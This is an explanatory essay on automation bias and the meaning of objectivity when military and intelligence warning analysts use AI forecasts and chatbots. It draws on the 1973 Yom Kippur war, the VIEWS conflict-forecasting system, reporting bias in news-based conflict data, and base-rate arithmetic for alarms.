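# Automation bias and objectivity in AI early warning for military and intelligence analysts

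## What warning analysts do and what the machines add

Warning analysts are intelligence analysts who watch for signs of attack, war or political upheaval and alert decision-makers in time for them to act. Their work became a specialism after the Second World War, when Western governments, remembering Pearl Harbor and facing the start of the Cold War, feared an attack without a declaration of war. Warning analysts now get help from chatbots and from early-warning systems, which turn data into an alert or a probability of future conflict. People disagree about whether this help makes analysts' judgments more objective. People who work with machines can fall into automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An incident involving a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is one reason this concerns commanders as well as researchers.

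### From indicator to decision

Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, and her *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is the unclassified version of a textbook she wrote for colleagues in the early 1970s. It distinguishes indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before a war, and analysts keep lists of such steps. An indication is information that somebody is taking one. On the afternoon of 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Israeli intelligence received a report that Soviet diplomats and their families were leaving Syria for home, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. That report was an indication, and the step it described, the departure of an ally's families, is an indicator.

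In the next step, assessment, the analyst puts together indications from weeks or months and judges what the adversary is likely to do. Grabo warns against relying on the newest reports, because indications may decrease in the last days before a surprise attack, and a reader of the daily summary may then think the danger is passing. Counting indications is not enough either, since a few facts sometimes matter more than a long list. The resulting judgment is a probability, because nobody can prove in advance an event that depends on other people's decisions. Grabo calls warning a hypothesis "whose validity can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late".

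Someone then has to receive the warning. The Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that organises this work across the US military, defines a warning as a "communication and acknowledgment of dangers", so a report that no one reads does not qualify. Even a warning that is received can fail at the last step, when someone must decide whether to act on it. In Grabo's example, from Korea in 1950, a US interagency committee issued a judgment on 15 November that she considers a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention. No one ordered the advance towards the Chinese border to stop, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

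In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, Woocher (2008) objects for this reason to the common picture of warning as an alarm bell. In his account, an analyst estimates where and when the risk is greatest, explains the threat and how it might unfold, and gets the explanation to people who can act on it. The clearest claims made for machines so far concern the first task, estimating where and when.

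### The errors that machines are meant to correct

Israel's failure to anticipate the 1973 war is a standard case in the study of intelligence failure. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, gave as the first reason for the failure an "obdurate adherence" to what intelligence officers called "the conception". This consisted of two linked assumptions: that Egypt would not go to war before it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. It followed that as long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, military preparations on either front had to mean something other than war. The director of military intelligence had also assured the armed forces that he could warn them early enough for an orderly call-up.

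He could not. According to the commission's partial report (*Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, annotated English text), he gave notice at about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October that war would begin on both fronts at 18.00. The attack came at 14.00 (Spinder, 2016, *The Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War of 1973*), and Israel did not complete its mobilisation until 9 October.

Confirmation bias is the habit of reading ambiguous evidence to fit what one already believes. In *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, Cooper (2024), a US Army intelligence officer, writes that Israeli analysts examined incoming reports only in relation to the conception. The organisation reinforced this habit. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, reports that an intelligence officer received a reprimand for predicting a Syrian attack just before the war. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski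 (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, link the surprise to a wish for a firm answer and an end to ambiguity.

Anchoring means starting from a known reference point and adjusting too little. Woocher expects it mostly in estimates of size, such as the number of dead in a civil war. But analysts in 1973 arguably did something similar when they judged Arab strength by starting from Israel's 1967 victory.

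Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary weighs costs and gains as the analyst would. US analysts seem to have made this mistake about the same war. They believed that Arab military inferiority made an attack unlikely, and according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they did not explore whether Arab leaders might risk defeat for a political purpose. Penney, in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, quotes the US post-mortem from that December, which judged the conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

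Analysts are also inconsistent. Two analysts can read the same file and reach different judgments, and so can one analyst on different days. Grabo lists things that affect how a person receives a warning, from knowledge of history and confidence in the briefer to what he had for breakfast.

A machine that gives the same answer to the same data would remove that last fault. This probably would not have helped in 1973, when Israeli intelligence suffered from too much agreement. Grabo observes that over many crises a minority of analysts, scattered across the agencies, reached the most nearly correct judgment, and that adding more people often diluted it. The Department of Defense directive likewise lists a hearing for minority opinions as a benefit of its network. Consistency is worth having when the common answer is right, but otherwise it spreads the same mistake to everyone.

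More data might not have helped much either. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, notes that studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war all found that analysts had reliable warning intelligence but misread it. Analysts can also err in either direction. Woocher concludes from the psychological literature that policymakers will tend to resist calls for prevention, while warning analysts will tend to overestimate risk, partly because people judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. In 1973, however, analysts underestimated the risk. A tool that raised or lowered every estimate would therefore correct some of these errors and worsen others.

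Statistics has its most obvious advantage in avoiding a fault that Woocher calls base-rate neglect. The base rate is how often an event happens across all the cases being watched. Woocher puts it at roughly two new major armed conflicts a year worldwide over several decades. An unbiased analyst would start from that rate before considering the dispute in question. Governments often put country experts in charge of warning, but these experts are especially prone to skip this step because their expertise lies in the particulars.

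### Sensor alarms, forecasts and chatbots

"Machine warning" covers three things. The oldest is the sensor alarm, in which a radar or other sensor detects forces already moving towards their target and alerts a commander or a watch centre. Grabo calls this tactical warning and regards it as a matter for operations more than for national intelligence. The alarm may come minutes before a missile hits or hours before a column of tanks arrives. It doesn't show why the attack is coming, and the people who receive it have little time to find out.

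Statistical conflict forecasts use records of past violence and other data to estimate how likely conflict is in each country or district over the coming months to years. Political scientists built the first ones. The forecasts are most useful to analysts and officials who have to decide which places deserve attention. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) gives the example of VIEWS, a research project that ran a competition between models of conflict in Africa. Forecasts this far ahead fall under strategic warning, which in Grabo's usage can come weeks or months before an attack. The Department of Defense directive extends the term to events beyond the period of the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan.

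Chatbot-assisted assessment is the newest method. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI trained to produce text. Cooper lists what an intelligence analyst might do with one: summarise long documents, translate, gauge opinion in public sources, help to draft an assessment and look for flaws in it. A chatbot isn't tied to a particular forecast period. A user can ask about tonight or about 2030 and get a fluent paragraph either way, which makes it harder to tell what evidence the answer rests on.

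Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for a US policy organisation and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found in April 2025 that people still did most of the warning work in both countries and used AI tools only for particular purposes. They judged that no AI system at that time could reliably predict geopolitical crises, mainly because such crises are rare and their records incomplete, and because many depend on the impulse of one person.

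### Relying on a machine too much or too little

All these tools are decision-support systems, which give a person an assessment or recommendation to accept or reject. The person can err by accepting one that is wrong or rejecting one that is right.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, or to delegate too much thinking to it, even when there is contrary evidence. This bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong machine advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to notice or act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who treats a false radar track as an attack makes an error of commission. An error of omission might occur when an analyst stops reading cables from a country's capital because a forecast ranks the country as low risk,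 and is then surprised by a coup even though the cables described the plot.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. An analyst shows it by overruling a sound forecast because "this country is different," which is easy to say when one neglects base rates.

Relying heavily on a machine is therefore not an error in itself. In Kahn's example, the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they do and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy can know this because aircraft take off from carriers all the time. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so a warning analyst has far less evidence for judging how much to trust a machine, and may be unable to tell too much trust from too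 little until the event.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call a machine objective may mean that it applies the same procedure to every case, that its output does not depend on what the user wants, or that it is accurate. One of these can easily be true without the others. In 1973, for example, Israeli analysts measured report after report against the same conception, which led them to the wrong conclusion each time.

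The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their official standard for objectivity in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the heading "Objective", the directive requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and consider contrary information. They must also not let earlier judgments unduly constrain them when new developments call for a change. These requirements go beyond following a uniform procedure, and they read almost like a response to the conception.

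Under a separate standard, "Independent of political consideration", analysts may not shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a preferred policy. The 2007 version combined objectivity and political independence, asking for "objective assessments" that were not distorted to support a policy, as FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* records. Accuracy is a third requirement, one of nine rules of tradecraft. Analysts must make the most accurate judgments the information allows and must not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong. They must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent, so that their judgments can be checked afterwards.

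How far machines meet these demands depends on the type of machine. A statistical forecast applies the same formula to every country, whatever its reader hopes to find, although people chose its data and decided what counts as a conflict. Its accuracy has to be measured. A chatbot answers a question that the user has worded, and the wording can reflect the user's expectations. With either tool, the analyst still has a duty to know the assumptions behind a judgment. The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their "data and methodologies", which would be hard for an analyst who cites a forecast without knowing how it was produced.

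People also disagree about when a human product meets the standard. Lyngaas's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised after a review found that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. A critic in Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence* replies that the director offered no evidence for the charge and treats the retractions themselves as political interference. An agency that wanted to train a model on "objective" past assessments would have to take a side in this dispute.

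### What advocates and critics expect

Balakrishnan and colleagues base their case for AI early warning on the limits of human analysts, who are short of time, can read only a fraction of incoming information and may hold on to outdated views of the world. A system that runs day and night could follow troop movements in the countries that matter most to a government and flag anomalies in those that few analysts watch. It could also apply the same risk indicators everywhere and search decades of records for patterns that people have missed. Under the proposal, analysts would treat model outputs as data points to compare, not as finished intelligence.

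Critics accept much of this but worry about how analysts will use the systems. Machine coverage is most valuable for countries that no analyst is watching, but an omission error is also hardest to catch there. Kahn, who favours military use of AI, argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless training, testing and procedures prepare that person to judge its output. Cooper worries about errors buried in the training data. A model trained on old intelligence assessments would pick up their biases and perhaps amplify them, and its output could then become training data for the next model. A system trained on Israel's own assessments in the summer of 1973 would probably have learned the conception.

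Both camps want to keep the analyst. They disagree mainly about whether the analyst can tell when the machine is wrong, and how much effort that takes. Cooper admits that the time spent double-checking a chatbot's work makes its usefulness questionable for now, but he expects the effort to prove worthwhile as agencies test the models and improve the data behind them.

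## How a conflict forecast is built and what its data leave out

To know when a forecast is wrong, an analyst needs to know what went into it. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is a good example because its developers publish both the forecasts and the code. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, who introduced the system, wanted it to be "maximally transparent" and to have uniform coverage. People make choices at every step of the process, starting with the reporter who decides whether an attack is worth a story.

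### From a news report to a forecast

Most of the data on violence start as newswire stories from agencies such as Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Xinhua. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) describes how coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) find the stories in a commercial news archive and enter each deadly event by hand. They record the date, the place, the two sides, the type of violence and an estimate of the deaths. They leave out most of the story's other contents, including any mention of a ceasefire that has just collapsed. The work is slow, so even the preliminary data arrive at least a few weeks after the event.

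VIEWS then groups the deaths by calendar month and country. For Africa and the Middle East, it also groups them by map cell, a square half a degree on each side, or about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator. The result is a table with one row for each place and month. Nearly all the map-cell rows record zero deaths. In the data that *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) used for those two regions, only 0.2 percent of observations had any deaths.

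According to VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the forecast gives the expected number of battle deaths in each place and month, and the probability that deaths will reach a threshold. The threshold is 25 deaths in a month for a country and one for a map cell. The forecast covers only state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government and the sides are fighting over territory or over who governs.

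The models need predictors to make these estimates. Predictors are facts about a place that might help forecast what will happen there. Besides past violence, PRIO (2025) lists socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions.

An algorithm then takes the table's data for, say, Chad in March 2005, estimates the deaths there six months later, compares the estimate with the recorded number and adjusts its formula to reduce the error. It repeats this for all the rows until the errors stop shrinking. A formula that works six months ahead may work badly at three years, so Hegre et al. (2020) trained each model separately for every number of months ahead, from one to 36. The forecast for s months ahead is f<sub>s</sub>(x), where x is everything the table holds for a place this month. The final forecast combines many such models, together called an ensemble.

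For the release with data up to August 2023, the VIEWS team had trained the models on data from 1990 to 2017 and calibrated them on data from 2018 to 2021. It then fed in the latest data and published forecasts for September 2023 to August 2026. The forecasts therefore applied patterns learned from older wars to recent data.

In late 2025 PRIO published the system's forecasts for 2026, including 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, so the system responds to news. But the forecast for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 deaths already recorded for 2025. PRIO says that the forecasts tend to be conservative and that the model allows for the war ending. Each published number is an average over possible outcomes. If a war were equally likely to kill 50,000 people or 6,000,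 the average would be 28,000, which is far from both outcomes.

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which also codes news reports by hand, runs a similar service called the Conflict Alert System. It forecasts the number of violent events over the coming months, whereas VIEWS forecasts deaths over the coming years. A bombing that kills forty people and a skirmish that kills one each count as one event, so the two systems can rank the same countries differently without either being wrong. ACLED's system also shows which variables drove each forecast, and Schincariol thinks this kind of openness helps persuade officials and aid organisations to use a forecast.

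### What the designers decide

The choice of what to predict probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. In 2025 more than 76,000 people died in one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or an armed group. Homeland Security Newswire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, which summarises a PRIO report, adds that most of these killings took place in Sudan, particularly in the massacre at El-Fasher that October. The VIEWS models used from 2018 to 2021 covered this kind of violence, but the current model does not, although the team plans to add it again. PRIO compared its forecast for Sudan with about 7,200 recorded deaths for 2025, a figure that includes only deaths in state-based conflict. An official who used that forecast to judge the danger to people in Sudan would have missed most of the killing.

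Thresholds also leave out some conflicts. A country with 20 battle deaths every month loses 240 people a year but never reaches the 25 deaths a month that count as conflict in the monthly forecast. The final annual dataset, against which the VIEWS team checks its forecasts, includes two opponents only if their fighting killed at least 25 people in the calendar year. Suppose a new rebellion begins in November and kills 20 people by New Year. A warning issued in October would have been right, but the final dataset would contain no conflict for that year to match it.

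Forecasters also choose which predictors and models to use. The fatalities model in the ViEWS (2022) technical report used data that outsiders could not see, from a company called Political Risk Services. The team planned to drop these data from the live version, presumably because a public system should run on public data. Two years earlier, Hegre et al. had revised the set of models after finding that a few poor ones, weighted equally with the good ones, were making the forecasts less sharp. Both changes seem reasonable, and both changed the forecasts for real countries.

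Some choices are hard to see even in open code. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) gives the example of how quickly past violence loses weight in the original 2019 version of VIEWS. The designers chose a half-life of 12 months, with little explicit justification. Violence that ended m months ago therefore has a weight of (1/2)<sup>m/12</sup>, which is one eighth after three years. With a half-life of six months, the weight would have been one sixty-fourth, and places with a recent war would have looked safer. Von der Maase thinks the choice may well have been sensible, but he would prefer to estimate such numbers from the data.

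### Which attacks reach the data

All of this assumes that the death counts are roughly right. The best test so far comes from Afghanistan, where US and Coalition forces kept their own log of almost all insurgent attacks. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news and found that those in places with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear. In the news-based data, phone coverage also seemed to make violence more frequent, but it had no effect in the military data, so the apparent increase came from more reporting.

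An invented example shows how this affects a forecast. A district has two lethal attacks every month. Without phone coverage, each attack has a 30 percent chance of reaching journalists and being reported. After a company puts up a phone mast, that chance rises to 70 percent. A neighbouring district has no mast and suffers three attacks a month. If each attack is reported or missed independently of the others, the chance that a month is recorded as violent is one minus the chance that every attack goes unreported. With two attacks and no mast, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent.

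| District | Lethal attacks a month | Chance that each is reported | Attacks recorded a month, on average | Months recorded as violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mast | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 51% |
| After the mast | 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 91% |
| Neighbour without a mast | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 66% |

The mast makes the first district look more than twice as violent, although only the phone coverage there has changed. The district now looks more violent than its neighbour, which in fact has 50% more attacks. A model trained on these records would direct the analyst to the wrong district.

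Weidmann also proposed a way to detect the problem without military records. An attack that kills twenty people makes the news with or without a phone mast, so if phones affect only reporting, their apparent effect on violence should fade as attacks get deadlier. He applied this test to an earlier study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, who had found that mobile phones increased violence in Africa. He concluded that reporting could explain much of their result. In the appendix to their reply, Hollenbach and Pierskalla reran the test with events ordered in different ways and found patterns "not suggestive of reporting bias", so the African case is still in dispute. The Afghan evidence is stronger because the news reports can be compared with an independent record, but it comes from a single war in which foreign armies were logging the attacks.

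Published reports can still be wrong. In a second study, which he summarised for the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann matched 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 with news-based records of the same events. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 kilometres of the true one, and the errors grew away from densely populated areas. Such errors hardly matter for a forecast about Afghanistan as a whole, but they can easily move a death into the next cell on a map with cells 55 kilometres wide. UCDP marks how precise each location is, but Schincariol notes that most researchers keep the vague ones because conflict events are so scarce. The two sources agreed on casualty figures in about half the cases, and the media showed no general tendency to exaggerate or play down the numbers.

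*Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which researchers reran published studies using news-based data in place of the original high-quality administrative records of violence. The reruns did not reproduce most of the original results.

The same article traces some of the missing events to news coverage that has no written story. It examines the Associated Press's plans for covering protests and similar events during one month in 2023. The agency planned to cover 65 of them, 25 with only photographs or video. Conflict datasets generally rely on written stories, so anyone working from the agency's text would have missed these 25. Protests don't count as conflict in VIEWS, but an analyst watching for unrest would want to know about them.

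A journalist who covered Burkina Faso gave Shaver and colleagues another reason, saying that attacks killing six or ten soldiers no longer made international headlines because they happened too often. As a war becomes routine, news outlets report fewer of its attacks, and a model that treats fewer reports as fewer deaths may wrongly forecast an improvement.

Parkinson (2023), in *Unreported Realities*, gives reasons to doubt that a fixed correction, such as doubling the count in countries with few reporters, would solve these problems. She interviewed 15 journalists who worked in the Middle East and Africa, and found that coverage depends on where reporters happen to be, whom they know and what their editors want that year. Agence France-Presse stopped sending reporters into rebel-held Syria because it was too dangerous. A wire-service reporter in sub-Saharan Africa got few readers until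 she mentioned Donald Trump, and her editor then told her to work his administration into her stories as often as possible. A program that counts names in news text would record those mentions as if they reflected events in Africa. Parkinson argues that because such pressures come and go, nobody can predict the direction of the resulting bias. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they are enough to show that one fixed correction won't work.

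Coders also have to judge who took part in an event and how many events a report describes. ACLED says that reports from Afghanistan often identify the parties only as "militants" or "security forces", or combine several events in a province into one summary.

### Why outbreaks are harder than continuations

Despite these gaps, past violence is the best available predictor of future violence. Wars tend to cluster in time and space because fighting leaves behind weapons, grievances, unemployed soldiers and people who profit from disorder, all of which can spread across a border. Von der Maase cites research which found that a conflict can still affect a country's risk 25 years later.

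He also measured how well past violence alone can predict conflict. Using the same African data as the first version of VIEWS, he built a model whose only input was the record of earlier conflict deaths, with no data on income, politics or geography. Only the best VIEWS ensemble did better on average over three years, and only slightly, even though it used hundreds more variables. For the first three months, the simple model did better. The other variables seem to add less than their number suggests, at least for the next few months in places with recorded conflict deaths.

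A country at peace has a row of zeros in the record, which provides almost no information about it. Croicu and von der Maase, citing the economists Mueller and Rauh, go as far as to write that models built on past patterns have no ability to predict when new conflicts will appear. Such a model can extend a trend only once the trend is in the data, and by then the analyst has probably already read about it in the news.

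Adding more variables has limited benefit because outbreaks are rare. At Woocher's figure of about two new major conflicts a year, about 56 would have begun in the 28 years from 1990 to 2017. A dataset with one row per country per month would have about 64,000 rows for that period, given some 190 countries. An algorithm can learn from these rows that poor countries with weak institutions are at higher risk, but learning why war broke out in one of them in a particular month, and not at all in the others, is much harder.

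*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness. It reports that participants at an EU workshop in Brussels in March 2025 heard that machine learning works best in regions that are already unstable and struggles to predict the start of conflicts in previously peaceful societies. This limits its value to warning analysts, who need little help to predict that Ukraine will still be dangerous next year. PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. Such a list is useful for planning aid, but it is a weak test of warning because it consists largely of continuing wars.

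Relying on past violence also makes forecasts less precise about where violence will occur. Schincariol compared forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. An older version of VIEWS closely reproduced the previous year's pattern and spread it over the surrounding cells. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. His own method, which searches history for violence that spread in a similar shape, predicted eight such cells. Schincariol chose this example, and it covers only one stretch of border, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about which method forecasts better. His method also relies entirely on past violence, so it would have just as little to work with in a peaceful country.

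News text may help forecasters, since tension can appear in the news before anyone dies. Mueller and Rauh use an algorithm to sort articles into topics and track each topic's share of a country's coverage. Croicu and von der Maase consider this promising for predicting outbreaks but coarse, because it reduces every article to shares of 15 to 25 topics. They trained language models on the text itself, focusing on what each armed group was doing, and report that these models forecast escalation and de-escalation better than models based on conflict history. But they tested them on the 25 pairs of opponents that appeared most often in the news, which were all already fighting and were the least affected by thin coverage. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a war between groups that reporters have barely noticed.

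### RYAN, and indicators that an adversary can touch

Analysts can turn to a list of warning signs when statistics fail to predict an outbreak, but such lists can also mislead them. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, started a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had orders to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise strike, including lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues doubted an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. By his account, their reports then added to the fear that had led Moscow to draw up the list.

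A sign is evidence of a coming attack only if it appears more often before attacks than at other times. Officials work late for many reasons, so suppose that their office lights burn late on nine nights in ten before an attack and on eight nights in ten otherwise. Seeing the lights should then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.8, an increase of one eighth. Odds of one in a thousand would rise to about 1.1 in a thousand. Someone who only ticks off signs as they appear will see the list fill up and feel that the danger is growing, even when the signs are this weak.

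Statistical forecasts have a safeguard against this mistake. VIEWS fits its models to peaceful months as well as violent ones, so a predictor that is present all the time gets little weight. The KGB had no comparable check, because no one had ever launched the kind of attack it was looking for. Modern analysts face the same difficulty with any event that has few or no precedents, and using a computer to add up the ticks would only make the total look more official without solving the problem.

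RYAN's officers misled their own headquarters with no deception by NATO. An adversary who knows what a warning system monitors can deliberately mislead its users by withholding information or planting misleading information.

The simpler way to distort a forecast is to keep information out of its data. Shaver and colleagues note that governments can restrict what journalists find out by blacking out the internet, as probably happened after protests in Iran in 2022 and in India in 2018. Parkinson adds arrests, threats and the refusal of visas. These governments were presumably more concerned about protesters and newspapers than about forecasting models, but their restrictions still affect the data. An attack that nobody reports is recorded as a zero, which the model then counts as evidence of calm. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, analyse a subtler case, in which a government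 decides how much of its own illegitimate violence to admit, knowing that outside organisations may investigate. The resulting figures depend on the government's calculations as well as on the number of dead.

Governments and armed groups can use the same channels to feed stories to reporters. According to Parkinson, many foreign news outlets in Moscow during the Cold War relied on a fixer (a local helper who finds sources and translates) with known links to the KGB, who gave them both true stories and propaganda. More recently, a television producer showed Parkinson messaging groups in which members of a country's security elite sent tips to reporters, some of whom took their stories and quotes directly from the feed. ACLED warns that the Taliban's news outlet had reasons to share biased information about attacks. When a coder finds three reports of a battle, all three may come from the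 same press officer.

An adversary can also make an indicator less useful by repeating it without attacking. If an army moves to the border every spring and goes home every summer, a model will learn that such movements mean little, and it will be right until the year the army invades. Human analysts make this mistake too, but they can ask whether the adversary wants them to get used to the movements, which data on deaths and incomes don't show.

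In VIEWS, slow-changing predictors such as geography would be nearly impossible to fake, and a large war is hard to hide. Recent death counts are easier to influence, and they matter most for forecasts of the next few months. Publishing the code helps outsiders find errors, but in principle it also helps an adversary see which inputs to target. An agency that kept its model secret would avoid that risk but lose much of the outside checking.

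### Whether such a forecast is objective

VIEWS comes closest to objectivity in the sense of using the same procedure for every case, although its detailed map forecasts cover only Africa and the Middle East. A uniform procedure can't correct for uneven data. In the phone mast example, the model ranks the two districts wrongly because it treats them the same way.

It is also fairly independent of what the user wants, and anyone can inspect the list of variables that VIEWS publishes with its code. Funding has had some influence on which places VIEWS covers. In 2021 it extended its forecasts to the Middle East with money from a UN commission for the region. That is a much smaller worry than a funder influencing what the forecasts say. Several systems now exist and they measure different things, so a user who wants to play down a crisis can still quote whichever gives the lowest number.

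Accuracy is the hardest of the three to establish. The VIEWS team rightly tests its forecasts on months that the models have not seen, but the record of those months comes from UCDP, and so largely from the same news agencies that supplied the inputs. If attacks in a remote district never reach the news, a forecast of peace there will count as correct. In the neighbouring district of the example, a model could give a 66 percent chance of violence every month and match the records perfectly, even though people were dying there every month.

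Only a separate source can expose an error like that, as the military log did in Afghanistan. Academic forecasters rarely have such a source, but intelligence agencies often have their own reports from the places concerned. They could use these reports to check where the public data are sparse before relying on a forecast. The reports also have gaps, because agencies collect the most information where they already expect trouble.

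## From a probability to an alarm

Even with complete data, a forecast gives only a probability. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before a watch officer alerts a minister. When the event is rare, most workable thresholds produce more false alarms (alerts followed by no event) than true ones.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical system that watches 190 countries for a year covers 2,280 country-months. Conflict breaks out in ten of those country-months. The system raises the alarm in 80 percent of the months with an outbreak and in 5 percent of the others. It catches eight outbreaks, misses two and gives about 114 false alarms (5 percent of 2,270), so only about one alarm in 15 is right.

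Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the alarm rate in outbreak months divided by the alarm rate in other months:

(10 / 2,270) × (0.80 / 0.05) = 0.07, or about 1 to 14

The alarm multiplies the odds of an outbreak by 16. That is strong evidence compared with the office lights on the KGB's list, which multiplied the odds in the earlier example by 1.125. But the odds started at 1 to 227, so an outbreak remains unlikely even after the alarm.

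Ten outbreaks a year is a generous assumption. Woocher counts two major new conflicts a year, and at that rate only one alarm in 72 would be right. Even with ten outbreaks a year, a system that caught all of them would be right only once in 12 alarms. Halving the original system's false-alarm rate would help more, since one alarm in eight would then be right. If the original system watched only places where conflict broke out in one month in ten, 64 percent of its alarms would be right. A developer's claim to detect 80 percent of outbreaks therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know the false-alarm rate and the base rate.

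Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The invented system classifies 95 percent of months correctly, but a useless system that never raised the alarm would classify 99.6 percent correctly.

The alarms are still useful. A country with an alarm is about 15 times as likely as the average country to have an outbreak that month, and a country without an alarm has a risk of about 1 in 1,100. The system raises about ten alarms a month, so an analyst with time to study ten countries would do much better to study the ones with alarms than to pick ten at random.

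### What the threshold depends on

Whether a chance of one in 15 justifies action depends on what the action costs and what it would save. Suppose acting costs C whether or not conflict follows, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of conflict is p, acting saves p × L on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

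Suppose an aid agency can move food into a district for $200,000, which would save it $5 million in emergency flights if fighting cuts the roads. Its threshold is therefore 4 percent. A defence ministry could send a battalion to the same district for $30 million and avert losses of $100 million, so its threshold is 30 percent. If both receive a forecast of 6.6 percent, the agency should move the food, because it would spend $200,000 to save an expected $330,000. The ministry should keep the battalion at home, because it would spend $30 million to save an expected $6.6 million. The ministry might still update its evacuation list if that costs $10,000 and would avert a loss of $1 million, because the threshold for that step is 1 percent.

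Real decisions are harder to put into dollars. Someone has to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and how much it counts against sending troops that doing so may frighten a neighbour into attacking. Statistics can't settle such questions. A designer who colours a country red on a map because its risk is above 10 percent has settled them for every user.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on explicit rules for using forecasts. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), they are developing a protocol that would feed the forecasts automatically into decisions, and a method for parametric insurance, which pays out when an index reaches a level fixed in advance. Somebody must choose that level before the crisis, and others can question the choice. Most users are less open about how they use the forecasts. PRIO knows that the British,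 German and Canadian governments use them, but it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities.

Users can also choose how severe an event they want to be warned about. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the probability of every possible death toll, and so the probability that deaths will reach any chosen number. The paper uses the same thresholds as VIEWS, but an official worried about a catastrophe could ask about 1,000 deaths.

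The probability should therefore be objective, in the sense of being independent of the user's wishes, while the threshold should depend on what the user values. If an analyst raises an estimate from 7 to 30 percent because a war would be terrible, the consequences will be counted twice, since the minister will weigh them again.

### Skill and willingness to warn

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, separates an observer's skill from their willingness to raise the alarm. Applied to conflict warning, the theory treats the evidence of coming conflict in each country and month as a single number. The numbers for quiet months form one bell curve, and those for outbreak months form another that is centred on a higher value and overlaps the first. The observer raises the alarm whenever the number passes a chosen threshold.

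The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, represents skill. Its usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the invented system, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Moving the line changes both rates but not d′.

| Willingness to warn | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks caught, of 10 | False alarms a year | Alarms that are right |
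|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5.6 | 23 | 1 in 5 |
| Medium | 5% | 8.0 | 114 | 1 in 15 |
| High | 20% | 9.5 | 454 | 1 in 49 |

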